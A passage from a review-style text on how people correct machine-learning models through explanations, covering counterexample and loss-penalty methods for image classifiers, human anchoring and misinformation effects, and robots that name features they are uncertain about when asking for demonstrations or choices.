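People in the income study objected to the weight a model put on marriage or gender, but the model learned only from their labels. Explanatory interactive learning uses such objections in training. An image classifier highlights the regions behind its answer, a person marks any that should not count, and further training makes the classifier rely less on the marked regions. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* that researchers have studied the training methods far more than the people. So there is decent evidence that a correct mark can change what a classifier relies on, but much less that people place their marks better after seeing the classifier's reasons.

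### From a marked region to a changed model

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The scanner on the ward for its sickest patients prints a small mark in the corner of each image, so the mark appears on most pneumonia images and few others. A classifier can score well by detecting the mark, but it will then fail at a hospital whose scanner doesn't print one. People can't detect this problem from the classifier's accuracy on the first hospital's images.

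More labels may make this worse. When a radiologist confirms a correct answer of "pneumonia", the training set gains another image in which the mark and the disease occur together. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe such answers as right for the wrong reasons. Their method, CAIPI, deals with them in a loop:

1. The program picks an image, usually one on which the classifier is uncertain, and predicts its label.
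2. It hides different parts of the image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The regions with the largest weights become the explanation.
3. The person checks the answer and the regions. If the answer is wrong, they supply the right label. If the answer is right but a highlighted region is irrelevant, they mark that region.
4. For each marked region, the program makes several copies of the image with the same label and different content in that region.
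5. It adds these counterexamples to the training set and retrains the classifier.

In the X-ray example, the radiologist selects the corner containing the mark, and the copies show the same lungs with different content in that corner. If 90 of the 100 pneumonia images carry the mark, and the radiologist corrects 30 of those, adding three unmarked copies of each would cut the marked share from 90% to 47%. The mark would then predict pneumonia less well, without changing how well the lungs predict it. Teso and Kersting allow the program to take the replacement content from other images with the same label, which would be a poor choice here because most of those images also carry the mark.

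Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already taken a more direct route, which was to change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, write it as a sum of three terms:

loss = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ A (∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

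The first term rewards right answers, where y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the classifier gives each label. The second term penalizes the classifier for relying on pixels the person marked as irrelevant. A is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere, x is the pixel's value, and the derivative measures how much the log probabilities would shift if that pixel changed slightly. The third term keeps the classifier's weights, θ, small. The two λs set the balance between the terms.

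A classifier with only two features, a shadow on the lung and the corner mark, shows what the second term adds. Suppose both features equal 1 in a pneumonia image. One classifier has a weight of 1 for the shadow and 3 for the mark, and another has weights of 4 and 0. Both reach a score of 4 and a 98.2% probability of pneumonia, so the first term is the same for both. With two labels, the derivative for a feature is its weight times (1 − 2ŷ), where ŷ is the probability of pneumonia. Once the radiologist has marked the corner as irrelevant, the second term is about 8.4 for the first classifier and zero for the second. The third term is smaller for the first classifier (10 against 16), so λ₁ has to be large enough for the second term to outweigh that difference.

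### What the corrections do to a classifier

Ross and colleagues found that models trained with their penalty generalised much better when test conditions differed from those in training. Satriani and colleagues tried both methods, separately and combined, on a classifier that judged gender from photographs that each showed one person. Before any correction, the classifier was 74.6% accurate, and 74% of the weight in its heat maps fell on the background. Across 22 variants, the background share fell as low as 49%. Accuracy rose in only two variants, by less than a percentage point, and fell by almost 12 points in the worst.

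With 257 test photographs, a difference of two or three points could be chance. The test photographs also came from the same collection as the training ones, so a background cue that helped in training would also help in the test. A classifier that stops using the cue can lose accuracy on this test and still be more reliable on images from elsewhere, so the X-ray classifier would need testing at another hospital.

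It also mattered which images people corrected. Active learning usually asks people about uncertain predictions, but a classifier that relies on the scanner's mark will be confident about the images that carry it. When Satriani and colleagues applied the counterexample method to confident, correct predictions, the background share ended between 58% and 71%. For uncertain predictions it ended between 70% and 82%, sometimes higher than at the start. The penalty has a related weakness, because with two labels the factor (1 − 2ŷ) is close to zero when the prediction is near 50%. Choosing uncertain images to save labels may therefore leave out the images whose reasons most need correcting.

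The researchers in that study simulated all the human feedback using the dataset's outlines of the person in each photograph. Those outlines didn't depend on what the classifier had highlighted, and a radiologist could likewise outline the lungs on every X-ray without seeing a heat map. As with the message sorter's word controls, a better classifier is evidence that this form of feedback works, but little evidence that the explanation helped.

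An explanation could still save a radiologist work by showing which images need attention, or reveal a cue nobody had thought to rule out, but only if that cue appears in the display. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested three classes of explanation on models that relied on misleading signals. The explanations exposed the signal only some of the time, even when the researchers used them to test for it. A radiologist who doesn't know about the signal is less likely to find it.

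In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024), the corrections came from real people, workers on Mechanical Turk. They looked at training images with the classifier's area of attention in red and answered yes or no to whether that area was relevant. For a smile classifier, they said whether they could tell from the red area if the person was smiling. Answering yes or no is much quicker than drawing outlines. Two people judged each image, and if they disagreed, the researchers did not use it to guide the classifier's attention. This check cannot catch an error that a persuasive display causes in both people.

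### When people's reasons resemble the model's

*Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised online experiment in which people saw either an image classifier's predictions alone or its predictions with explanations. They then gave the classifier feedback, including feedback on its reasons as distinct from its answer (rationale feedback). Explanations increased engagement and brought the content of people's feedback closer to the model's own reasoning, though how close varied with confidence.

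That resemblance could be good or bad. Imagine that the pneumonia classifier highlights the lower left lung and the corner mark. A radiologist who would otherwise have outlined both lungs might see the shadow in the lower left and outline only that, which is more useful feedback. A trainee might include the corner because the classifier did. Both people's reasons have moved towards the model's, and the trainee's will now teach it to keep using the mark. (If the task were to mark what should *not* count, as in CAIPI, overlap with the model's regions would mean the opposite, that people were rejecting them.)

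To distinguish anchoring from better-aimed feedback, researchers would need experts to agree in advance on the relevant region of each image. They could then measure how much each person's region overlaps with the experts' and, separately, with the model's, and compare people who saw the model's region with people who didn't. The informative images are those where the model's region is wrong. On these, anchoring would raise overlap with the model's region and lower overlap with the experts', while better-aimed feedback would raise overlap with the experts' region or leave it unchanged. Finally, researchers could retrain the classifier on each group's feedback and test it on images without the misleading cue. Resemblance between people's regions and the model's may not affect the results of that test, as it didn't when people reused a text classifier's highlighted words in the experiments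 of Smith-Renner and colleagues.

Pesenti and colleagues took two of these measurements, though they were studying whether the order in which people see a model's errors affects their corrections. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who first saw a system behave correctly later relied on it too much. Their own 713 participants reviewed a fictitious face detector. Each blurred photograph contained one face and a box showing where the detector had supposedly found it, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the face.

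In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 images, and a face detector had boxed the face correctly in 60% of them. One group saw most of the detector's errors early, one saw most of them late, and one saw them evenly spread. In all three groups, people's own boxes covered 75% to 76% of the true face area. Seeing most of the errors early made people slightly more independent of the detector, but this effect was clear only on hard images with a wrong box, where their boxes overlapped the detector's by 19%, against 24% in the other two groups.

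In the second experiment, people saw two sets of images, with an announced update to the detector in between. The detector was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the first set, depending on the group, and on 60% of the second set for everyone. After the update, all 354 people saw the same images, and each group covered 78% of the true face area on average. Agreement with the detector didn't differ significantly between the groups either, and neither experiment found any difference in trust. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to this kind of training, which seems right for tasks like theirs, given the large samples.

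The experiments are less reassuring about anchoring. People covered 80% of the face when the detector's box was right and 69% when it was wrong, and the gap was 15 points after the update. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because confirming a correct box earns a perfect score, while correcting a wrong one takes an accurate drag within six seconds. People's boxes overlapped the detector's wrong boxes by 18% in the first experiment and 31% in the second. Perfectly placed boxes would have overlapped them by about 13% and 19%, because many wrong boxes partly covered the face. The difference could reflect a modest pull towards the detector's box, but everyone saw a box, so nobody knows where people would have put theirs without one. The pull may be stronger for a trainee reading X-rays, since almost anyone can find a face.

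### Wrong reasons for right answers

A person who corrects a classifier's reasons will see many right answers with wrong reasons attached, and may learn from those reasons. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six images without help, then 12 in one of four conditions, then six more without help. The AI's answers for the middle 12 were always right. The researchers had a language model write the explanations, and for one group had it describe features that didn't belong to the named style.

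| What people saw (40 per group) | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the result a misinformation effect, borrowing the term for how false information can distort a person's memory of an event. The evidence for this effect is uneven. In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points below those who had seen correct ones, a difference of roughly half an image per person, with a corrected p-value of 0.085. They did about as well as people who had seen only the answers, and 12 points better than people who had worked without AI. These figures suggest that people learned something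 from the right answers and that wrong explanations added little to it.

The written descriptions are better evidence that wrong explanations did harm. At the end, people described what distinguished each style, and a language model graded their descriptions. Those who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than those who had seen only answers (p = 0.046), although the two groups classified buildings about equally well. In rationale feedback, a person's correction would be closer to these descriptions than to a label. Someone who had learned the wrong features could still label buildings correctly while approving a classifier's bad reasons.

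Wrong explanations also led some people to reject correct answers. The AI was never wrong, so any mistake people made with its help in the middle stage meant they had rejected correct advice. They rejected its advice 14% of the time with wrong explanations and 7.5% of the time with correct ones. But participants were not asked to find faulty reasons and had no way to report them. People who are looking for errors in an explanation may absorb fewer of them.

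Teso and Kersting suggest showing explanations only after some rounds of ordinary labelling, because early in training a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw attention to irrelevant parts of an image. The drawback is that people then miss the chance to correct the bad early explanations, which have the most to correct.

### Flaws that people can see but cannot correct

Showing people a model's flaws also affects how they feel about working with it. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, participants who saw the weak model's top words reported being more frustrated, trusting it less and being less willing to use it. Among those who saw explanations, 81% gave reasons that amounted to the model not being good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration, so participants were most frustrated when they saw an explanation but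 couldn't respond to it.

Explanations raised frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could give feedback, and the written comments mostly complained about the model's quality. This doesn't quite fit the researchers' expectation that people would be frustrated because they couldn't fix the faults they saw. With the strong model, explanations had no significant effect on frustration, and more people called it good enough when they could see its words (80% against 65%). People trusted the strong model less when they were asked for word feedback without seeing its words than when they had neither explanations nor a way to give feedback.

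Many people also expected the model to improve without feedback. Of those who had given the weak model none, 47% thought it would do better on new emails, and 53% thought it would now get right an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Smith-Renner and colleagues had suspected that explanations would encourage this belief by making the model look capable of reflecting on its mistakes, but they found no such effect. The belief could still weaken oversight, since people who expect a model to correct its own mistakes have less reason to report them.

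Correcting a model's errors can instead worsen people's impressions of it. Honeycutt and colleagues had 107 people review a face detector that stayed 80% accurate over three rounds. Some said only whether each result was right, and others also redrew the boxes around faces. Both groups' estimates of the detector's accuracy fell over time, and the people who redrew boxes were more likely to think it had got worse. Telling participants that the detector was learning from their feedback made no difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an obvious mistake makes it easier to remember. They saw no such effect with their text classifier, where the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion.

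Some of Smith-Renner's participants thought their feedback was inadequate, and most of these participants could give only labels. One doubted that a model could improve from being told it was wrong "without knowing how it made its mistake".

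## A robot that names the goal it is unsure about before a new demonstration

Merker and colleagues tested a robot that named the goal earlier demonstrations had taught it poorly, then asked for new ones, so that people didn't have to guess what it had misunderstood. The new demonstrations slightly improved the robot's reward function, whereas those given when it didn't name the goal made the function slightly worse. But the improvement depended on changing how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When it learned from them in the ordinary way, they were no more useful than those given when it didn't name the goal.

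### Why ignoring a goal looks like not caring about it

The robot scores each path with a linear reward, the same weighted sum as before:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the path's total for one feature, and each w is how much that feature matters to the person. The standard model treats the person as "noisily rational", with a single β for how reliable they are. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

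probability of a path ∝ exp(β₁w₁x₁ + β₂w₂x₂ + …)

Here β₁ is the attention the person pays to feature 1 while demonstrating. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright might have a high β for tilt and a β near zero for the laptop, even if both matter to them.

Suppose two paths differ only in how far they pass from the laptop, with x = 1 for the near path and x = 5 for the far one. Four people might choose between them as follows:

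| Person | Attention (β) | Weight (w) | Chance of taking the far path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the laptop and is paying attention to it | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| Cares about it but isn't paying attention | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Is paying attention but doesn't care | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Wants the cup near the laptop but isn't paying attention | 0 | −0.5 | 50% |

Only the attentive person who cares about the laptop would give different demonstrations from the others. The choice between near and far paths depends on β × w, which is zero for the other three, so they would produce the same mixture of paths however often they demonstrated the task. A robot that assumes everyone attends to everything will conclude that none of those three cares about the laptop.

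Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that if a learner knows nothing about how well a person pursues their goals, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because for any reasonable account of someone's goals and mistakes there is another of similar complexity in which the goals are reversed. The learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Asking someone to focus on the laptop is a fairly easy way to justify one such assumption, that they were paying attention to it, though this still depends on them doing as asked.

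### Finding the neglected feature

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady, so a cup that passes the laptop at 10, 45, 20, 60 and 35 cm suggests that the person wasn't controlling the distance. The variance of those distances is about 390 cm², but this is hard to interpret on its own because some features vary more than others whatever the person does.

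Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of features a demonstrator could attend to. They repeatedly drew ten random demonstrations from each one and recorded how much each feature varied. This gave them two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who ignored it.

Four features give 16 possible sets of neglected features, including the empty set. For each set, the robot calculates the probability of the observed variances if the person had ignored exactly those features, treating the features as independent. It multiplies this by the set's prior probability and picks the set with the highest result. Suppose the laptop variance is five times as likely if the person ignored the laptop, while the other three variances are more likely if the person attended to those features. If all the sets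 have equal prior probabilities, the robot will pick the one containing only the laptop.

Features that nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely. To avoid asking about them, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and dropped those it judged unnecessary. The filter uses common sense to partly settle whether a person ignored a feature or didn't care about it. It could fail someone with unusual preferences, because the robot would never ask about the apple even if that person wanted the cup kept away from it.

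Merker and colleagues' variance test also seems likely to miss poor coverage in the demonstrations, which they list as a cause of underspecified features. If the laptop stood at the far end of the table in every demonstration, its distance from the cup might hardly vary, and the robot could mistake this for careful attention by the demonstrator.

The robot also can't name a feature that isn't on its list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) addressed this by having a person guide the robot from states where the missing feature is strongly present to states where it isn't, so that the robot could learn the feature. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer which parts of the scene matter from an instruction that accompanies the demonstration, then trains the reward function to be insensitive to the other parts.

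### Weighting the old and new demonstrations differently

After the person gives new demonstrations, the robot has two sets made under different conditions. For the original set, it assumes the person paid little attention to the laptop and close attention to everything else. For the new set, it assumes the reverse. It then looks for a single set of weights that fits all the demonstrations.

The person in the table who cares about the laptop (w = 0.5) but wasn't paying attention to it might take the near path five times and the far path five times in their first ten demonstrations. After the robot asks them to focus on the laptop, they take the far path in nine out of ten. An ordinary learner pools all 20 demonstrations, 14 of which follow the far path, and estimates the weight as ln(14/6)/4, or about 0.21. If the robot instead assumes that the person paid no attention to the laptop at first,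 the first ten demonstrations carry no information about its weight, so the robot uses only the new ones and estimates ln(9/1)/4, or about 0.55, which is much closer to the true value.

The same adjustment protects what the robot has already learned about the cup. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt, and an ordinary learner would take that as evidence that tilting matters less. This robot assumes the person is paying little attention to tilt in the new demonstrations, so it mostly disregards the tilting.

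This worked well in simulation. The robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. When only one feature had been neglected, the robot recovered the true reward faster by asking about the feature it had detected than by asking about random ones, and it came close to matching a version that was given the neglected feature. But the simulated demonstrators attended to exactly the features the robot asked about, which real people may not do. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) similarly assumes that people's answers are accurate. It presents a method for choosing where a robot should ask for feedback and in what form, but tests it only in simulation.

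### Twelve people and a real robot arm

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table by moving the arm by hand. The experimenters told everyone the four goals, and repeated them before each condition: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics and stay away from people.

Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. With no guidance, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the watching condition, the robot first said "This is how I think I should do it" and carried out a path based on its current reward function. In the naming condition, it said it was uncertain how to handle a particular feature and asked the person to focus on that feature. After some practice, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about distance to people, and three for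 one that had learned too little about distance to the laptop.

The researchers trained a reward function on each set of three demonstrations plus a fixed set of flawed initial ones. They scored each function by the true reward of the paths it selected, as a fraction of the range of true rewards across all the test paths.

| | No guidance | Watched the robot | Heard the feature named |
|---|---|---|---|
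| Change in reward, main analysis | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Change in reward, ordinary learning throughout | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Distance from the person: mean (standard deviation) | 0.412 (0.022) | 0.393 (0.031) | 0.418 (0.099) |
| Distance from the laptop: mean (standard deviation) | 0.378 (0.062) | 0.360 (0.109) | 0.380 (0.137) |

The last two rows describe the demonstrations themselves, with higher values meaning a greater distance. The standard deviations measure how much participants differed from one another.

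In the main analysis, naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). The difference was small, just under 4% of the range of possible rewards, though it came from only three demonstrations per task.

### Why watching the robot didn't help

In the watching condition, people often misidentified the feature the robot had learned poorly. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised it in their demonstrations. The difference makes sense, because one path can look wrong in several ways. A mug that passes close to a laptop may also be tilted or too high above the table, and someone who only watches has to guess which of these the robot has misunderstood.

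Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) had found a similar problem in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. In a small pilot, they asked five people why a simulated robot arm had failed to put an object in the right place. None of the five identified the relevant properties, such as the object's colour or shape, more often than chance. In the main study, which used three kinds of simulated task, 20 people were significantly better at finding the cause when they saw a counterfactual demonstration, in which the robot succeeded after one thing in the scene had changed. For example, if a robot crashes while carrying a glass mug but succeeds with a ceramic one, the material is an obvious possible cause. Showing people a counterfactual is close to naming the cause, so this result fits Merker and colleagues' finding.

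But watching can help in other circumstances. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. After every five demonstrations, one of the two groups also watched five paths the robot would now take, which included successes and failures in proportion to how often each occurred. Everyone in that group eventually taught the robot to reach a goal from every square, while four people in the other group still hadn't after ten rounds. The people who watched also needed fewer demonstrations and were better at predicting what the robot would do, but they didn't report understanding it better or finding the task less demanding.

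The difference probably comes from what the robot had failed to learn. On the grid, it was missing demonstrations from certain starting squares, and a failed path showed people where to start next. One participant who had watched the paths realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side". With the mug, the robot had misjudged how much something mattered, and a single path doesn't show that well. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) found that replays of situations people had already demonstrated weren't enough to improve their teaching, and that they needed to see how well the robot generalised. Merker and colleagues showed one path before each request, so their result is stronger evidence against that display than against watching in general.

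### How much of the gain came from the explanation

The main analysis varied both whether the robot named the goal it was unsure about and how it learned. Merker and colleagues used the special weighting only in the naming condition, and ordinary learning, which assumes equal attention to every feature, in the other two. They also ran an ablation, which removes part of a method to see what it contributes. When the naming condition used ordinary learning too, the reward fell by 0.017, almost exactly as much as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the special weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though the trend still favoured naming.

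Merker and colleagues can reasonably defend their main comparison, because a robot that hasn't named a feature has no grounds for assuming that the person attended to it, and so couldn't properly use the weighting from the other conditions. The study therefore supports explanations as part of a complete system. It is much weaker evidence that explanations made the demonstrations themselves more useful. With the same ordinary learner, the naming and no-guidance conditions differed by only 0.001, although a study of 12 people could have missed a difference of about 0.01.

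The weighting also has two separate effects. It discounts what the original demonstrations suggest about the laptop, which requires only a correct diagnosis that the robot could use without telling anyone. It also treats the new demonstrations as being mainly about the laptop, which makes sense only if the person focused on it. The ablation switched both effects on or off together, so it can't show how much of the gain required an explanation. It could help to add a condition in which the robot discounts the original demonstrations but says nothing and learns from the new ones in the ordinary way.

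A robot could also ask people afterwards what they had attended to and base its weights on their answers. The participants did report which features they had emphasised. In the watching condition, using these reports might at least have kept the robot from inferring anything about the laptop from someone who had been concentrating on the table.

The ablation fits the broader point that feedback is only as informative as the learner's model of the person who gave it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the learner infers the wrong reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tried to change how people give feedback so that it fits the model. One of its methods was training people to follow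 a particular model. Another was rewording the question, which had significant effects only for some models in some settings. Naming a feature can change both the feedback and the learner's model of the person, because it directs the person's attention and lets the learner infer where that attention probably went.

### What people did when they heard the feature named

The explanation clearly changed people's demonstrations, though not always in the way the robot needed. With the explanation, people on average kept the mug barely farther from the named object than without guidance, but their demonstrations varied much more from person to person. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation was 4.5 times as large as without guidance.

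Merker and colleagues trace this to an ambiguity in the robot's sentence. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop demonstrated a safe working distance, and passed closer to the laptop than in the other conditions. Others kept the mug as far away as they could. The sentence names a feature but doesn't include the robot's current belief about it or the direction of the error. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. Showing the robot's current path along with the sentence might also help, but nobody in this study saw both.

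People also became less consistent on the features that the robot hadn't named. In the laptop task, the standard deviation for the mug's tilt was about twice as large as without guidance, and the task about the person showed nearly as large an increase. This is to be expected, since the experimenters had asked people to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. It may also explain why the ordinary learner gained nothing from the explanation, since it would have treated the more variable tilt as a sign that tilt mattered less. An explanation can improve feedback on one feature and worsen it on others, and the learner has to distinguish between them.

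The explanation didn't make teaching noticeably easier. Average workload scores were 25.6 with the feature named, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching. Neither the scores nor the time per demonstration differed significantly. Five people preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked watching said it gave them a concrete path to repair. One person who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to convey the correction. In a later study, Merker and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two paths, partly because a new demonstration puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to convey the feature.

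### An explanation that was always right

The study avoided two difficulties that a robot in someone's home would face. The robot's question is supposed to distinguish people who ignored a feature from people who don't care about it, but the experiment included only the first group, since participants had been told to care about all four goals, including the laptop. The participants also hadn't made the original mistakes themselves, because the initial demonstrations were the same for everyone. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

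The robot also always named the right feature, whatever the result of its variance test might have been. A wrong explanation could do more damage than an unhelpful one. Suppose the person had neglected the laptop, but the robot says it is uncertain about the mug's tilt. The person concentrates on the mug and pays even less attention to the laptop. The robot gives less weight to the original demonstrations of tilt, which were good, and keeps relying on the original ones about the laptop, which weren't. The weighting that produced the gain in the study would make the error worse.

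People might notice such a mistake if the robot asked them directly whether a property was relevant. In Peng and colleagues' study, the robot sometimes suggested ignoring a property that mattered for the goal, such as an object's colour when the instruction was to go to the blue one. People correctly rejected 79% of these suggestions but accepted the rest, even though they had the goal in front of them.

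## A robot that says what to attend to when it asks for a choice

A robot can show a person two paths and ask which is better, instead of asking for another demonstration. People also learn from the question, because they take it as a sign of what the robot is unsure about. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, built a robot that takes this into account when picking questions. People understood better what it had learned and stopped teaching it sooner, though the robot didn't behave any better. Merker and colleagues' robot tells people which feature to look at, and it learned more from their choices within ten questions. In simulation, though, keeping attention on one feature eventually held learning back.

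### Questions that teach the robot and inform the person

Suppose a robot has learned to stack dishes but doesn't yet know how high to carry them. To learn as fast as possible, it might ask a person to choose between a path that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot would learn a lot about height from the choice, but the person would probably think it was still confused about stacking.

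A question can also show what the robot has learned but teach the robot little. In both paths, the robot might stack the dishes but move up and down along the way, which suggests that it is unsure only about the height. If the paths have the same average height, the robot can't learn from the answer which height the person prefers.

Habibian and colleagues' robot scores each possible question on both counts:

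score = information gained + λ × clarity

The first term is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's preferences. Clarity is the probability that the person would assign to what the robot has actually learned, after seeing this question and the few before it. To estimate it, the robot assumes that people expect its paths to agree on the features it is sure about and differ on the others. A larger λ gives clarity more influence, and when λ is zero the robot considers only its own learning. For the dishes, a good compromise is to offer one path that stays low throughout and another that starts high, then comes down to stack them.

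As teaching goes on, each answer leaves the robot less to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the robot increasingly chooses what to ask based on clarity.

### What people learned from the questions

In an online survey, 50 people watched short sets of questions that the robot had chosen for clarity alone. They could tell which preferences it had learned and which it was unsure about (p < 0.001). In a second survey of 50 people, limiting each question to one preference rather than several made no significant difference.

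Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions each time. They did every task twice, once with questions chosen by the combined score and once with questions chosen only for how informative they were. They found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (all p < 0.01). But their ratings of the robot's final behaviour didn't differ significantly (p = 0.233).

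Another ten people took part in a follow-up study. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 combined questions, people recognised that the robot had learned which shelf to use and where on the shelf to put the cup, but not which cup to pick up. After 12 information-only questions, they were unsure about all three. In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but with information-only questions they kept going to the limit of 12.

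The revealing questions roughly halved the work, at least in one simple task, because people knew when to stop. The studies provide no evidence that people's answers taught the robot more per question.

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, suggest another reason people might keep answering information-only questions. A robot learns most from a choice between paths that its current estimate scores equally. With the kind of reward function they use, this leads it to show paths that score close to zero. As its estimate approaches the person's true preferences, those paths also score close to zero by the person's standards, so the paths it shows don't improve even though the robot is learning.

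They had 14 people teach one robot to hand over objects and another to express emotions through gestures. The information-only method had been the most accurate of three in simulated versions of similar tasks, but people ranked it last on average and rated it less adaptive than a method whose suggestions improved over time (4.48 against 5.18 on a scale from 0 to 8). Some of Habibian's participants may therefore have kept teaching because the paths still looked bad. That wouldn't explain how they spotted the missing cup preference, so spotting it is better evidence that they understood what the robot had learned.

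None of these studies included a robot that was confident and wrong. If such a robot chose its questions for clarity, it would tend to show two paths with the same mistake. A person might notice the mistake but couldn't correct it by choosing between the two paths.

### Asking for a reason, or saying where to look

Some of Habibian's participants didn't know which part of a question to focus on. One path might carry the dishes at the right height but fail to stack them, while the other stacked them but carried them at the wrong height. The researchers had expected people to choose based on the feature that mattered more to them. They later suspected that a robot can vary several features in a question meant to show people what it has learned, but should focus on one feature when it is trying to learn their preferences.

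In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had already asked people to compare two ways a simulated car could drive and then say which feature was most responsible for their preference. In a small pilot, people's choices were much more reliable when they were also asked about the feature. The estimated β, which is higher when people make fewer mistakes, was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. If one path is better by 0.5 units of reward, people would choose it 94% of the time with the extra question and 69% of the time without it.

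However, the two conditions used different questions. When the car was going to ask about features, it picked pairs of paths that differed on only a few of them, which probably made the choice easier. In the main study, ten people answered 20 questions of each type and then preferred the driving style learned with feature questions 74% of the time. But the car had learned from the features people named as well as from their choices, so the result doesn't show that the choices themselves improved.

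*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implicit communication, in which people watch a robot's behaviour and infer what it has learned, from explicit communication, in which the robot conveys this through a separate signal. Questions chosen for clarity are implicit communication. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues added an explicit signal that names the feature the robot is uncertain about, followed by the request "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories."

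### How attention changes a choice

As with demonstrations, the robot gives each feature its own β for how much attention the person pays to it. For a choice between paths A and B, the model is

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁w₁d₁ + β₂w₂d₂ + …)))

Here w is how much a feature matters to the person, and d is A's value on that feature minus B's. If the person ignores a feature, its β is zero and the feature does not affect the choice.

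Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.8 to the robot's distance from a person and 0.4 to its distance from a laptop, and β is 2.5 for any feature they attend to. Path A is better than B by 0.5 on the first feature and worse by 1.2 on the second. If they attend to both, the sum is 2.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.2) = −0.2, and they choose A 45% of the time. If they attend only to the distance from the person, the sum is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and they choose A 73% of the time, even though their preferences are the same.

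The robot therefore needs to know what they attended to. Suppose it already has the right weight for the laptop and uses many such choices to estimate the other weight, which is really 0.8:

| What the person attended to | How often they choose A | Estimate if the robot assumes they attended to both | Estimate if it assumes they attended to distance from the person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 45% | 0.80 | −0.16 |
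| Distance from the person only | 73% | 1.76 | 0.80 |

If the robot asks someone to focus and they keep weighing everything, it will conclude that they would slightly prefer it to come closer to people. If they focus but the robot doesn't take that into account, it will put far too much weight on keeping its distance. (Merker and colleagues' robot caps the overall size of its weights, so its estimate would stop short of 1.76, but it would still be too high.)

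When the robot gives its explanation, it sets the β of every other feature to exactly zero, which is a strong assumption about the effect of one sentence. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments that changed only the wording of a question about two paths in a simple driving game. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, moved their choices slightly towards the rule the researchers had in mind (p < 0.05). Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. In a version of the game that involved chance, a third wording significantly moved people towards a different rule from the intended one. These experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, and their questions didn't name a feature to attend to, which would have been a much plainer instruction. Still, the results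 are a reason to check what people attended to rather than assume it.

### Discarding what the demonstrations got wrong

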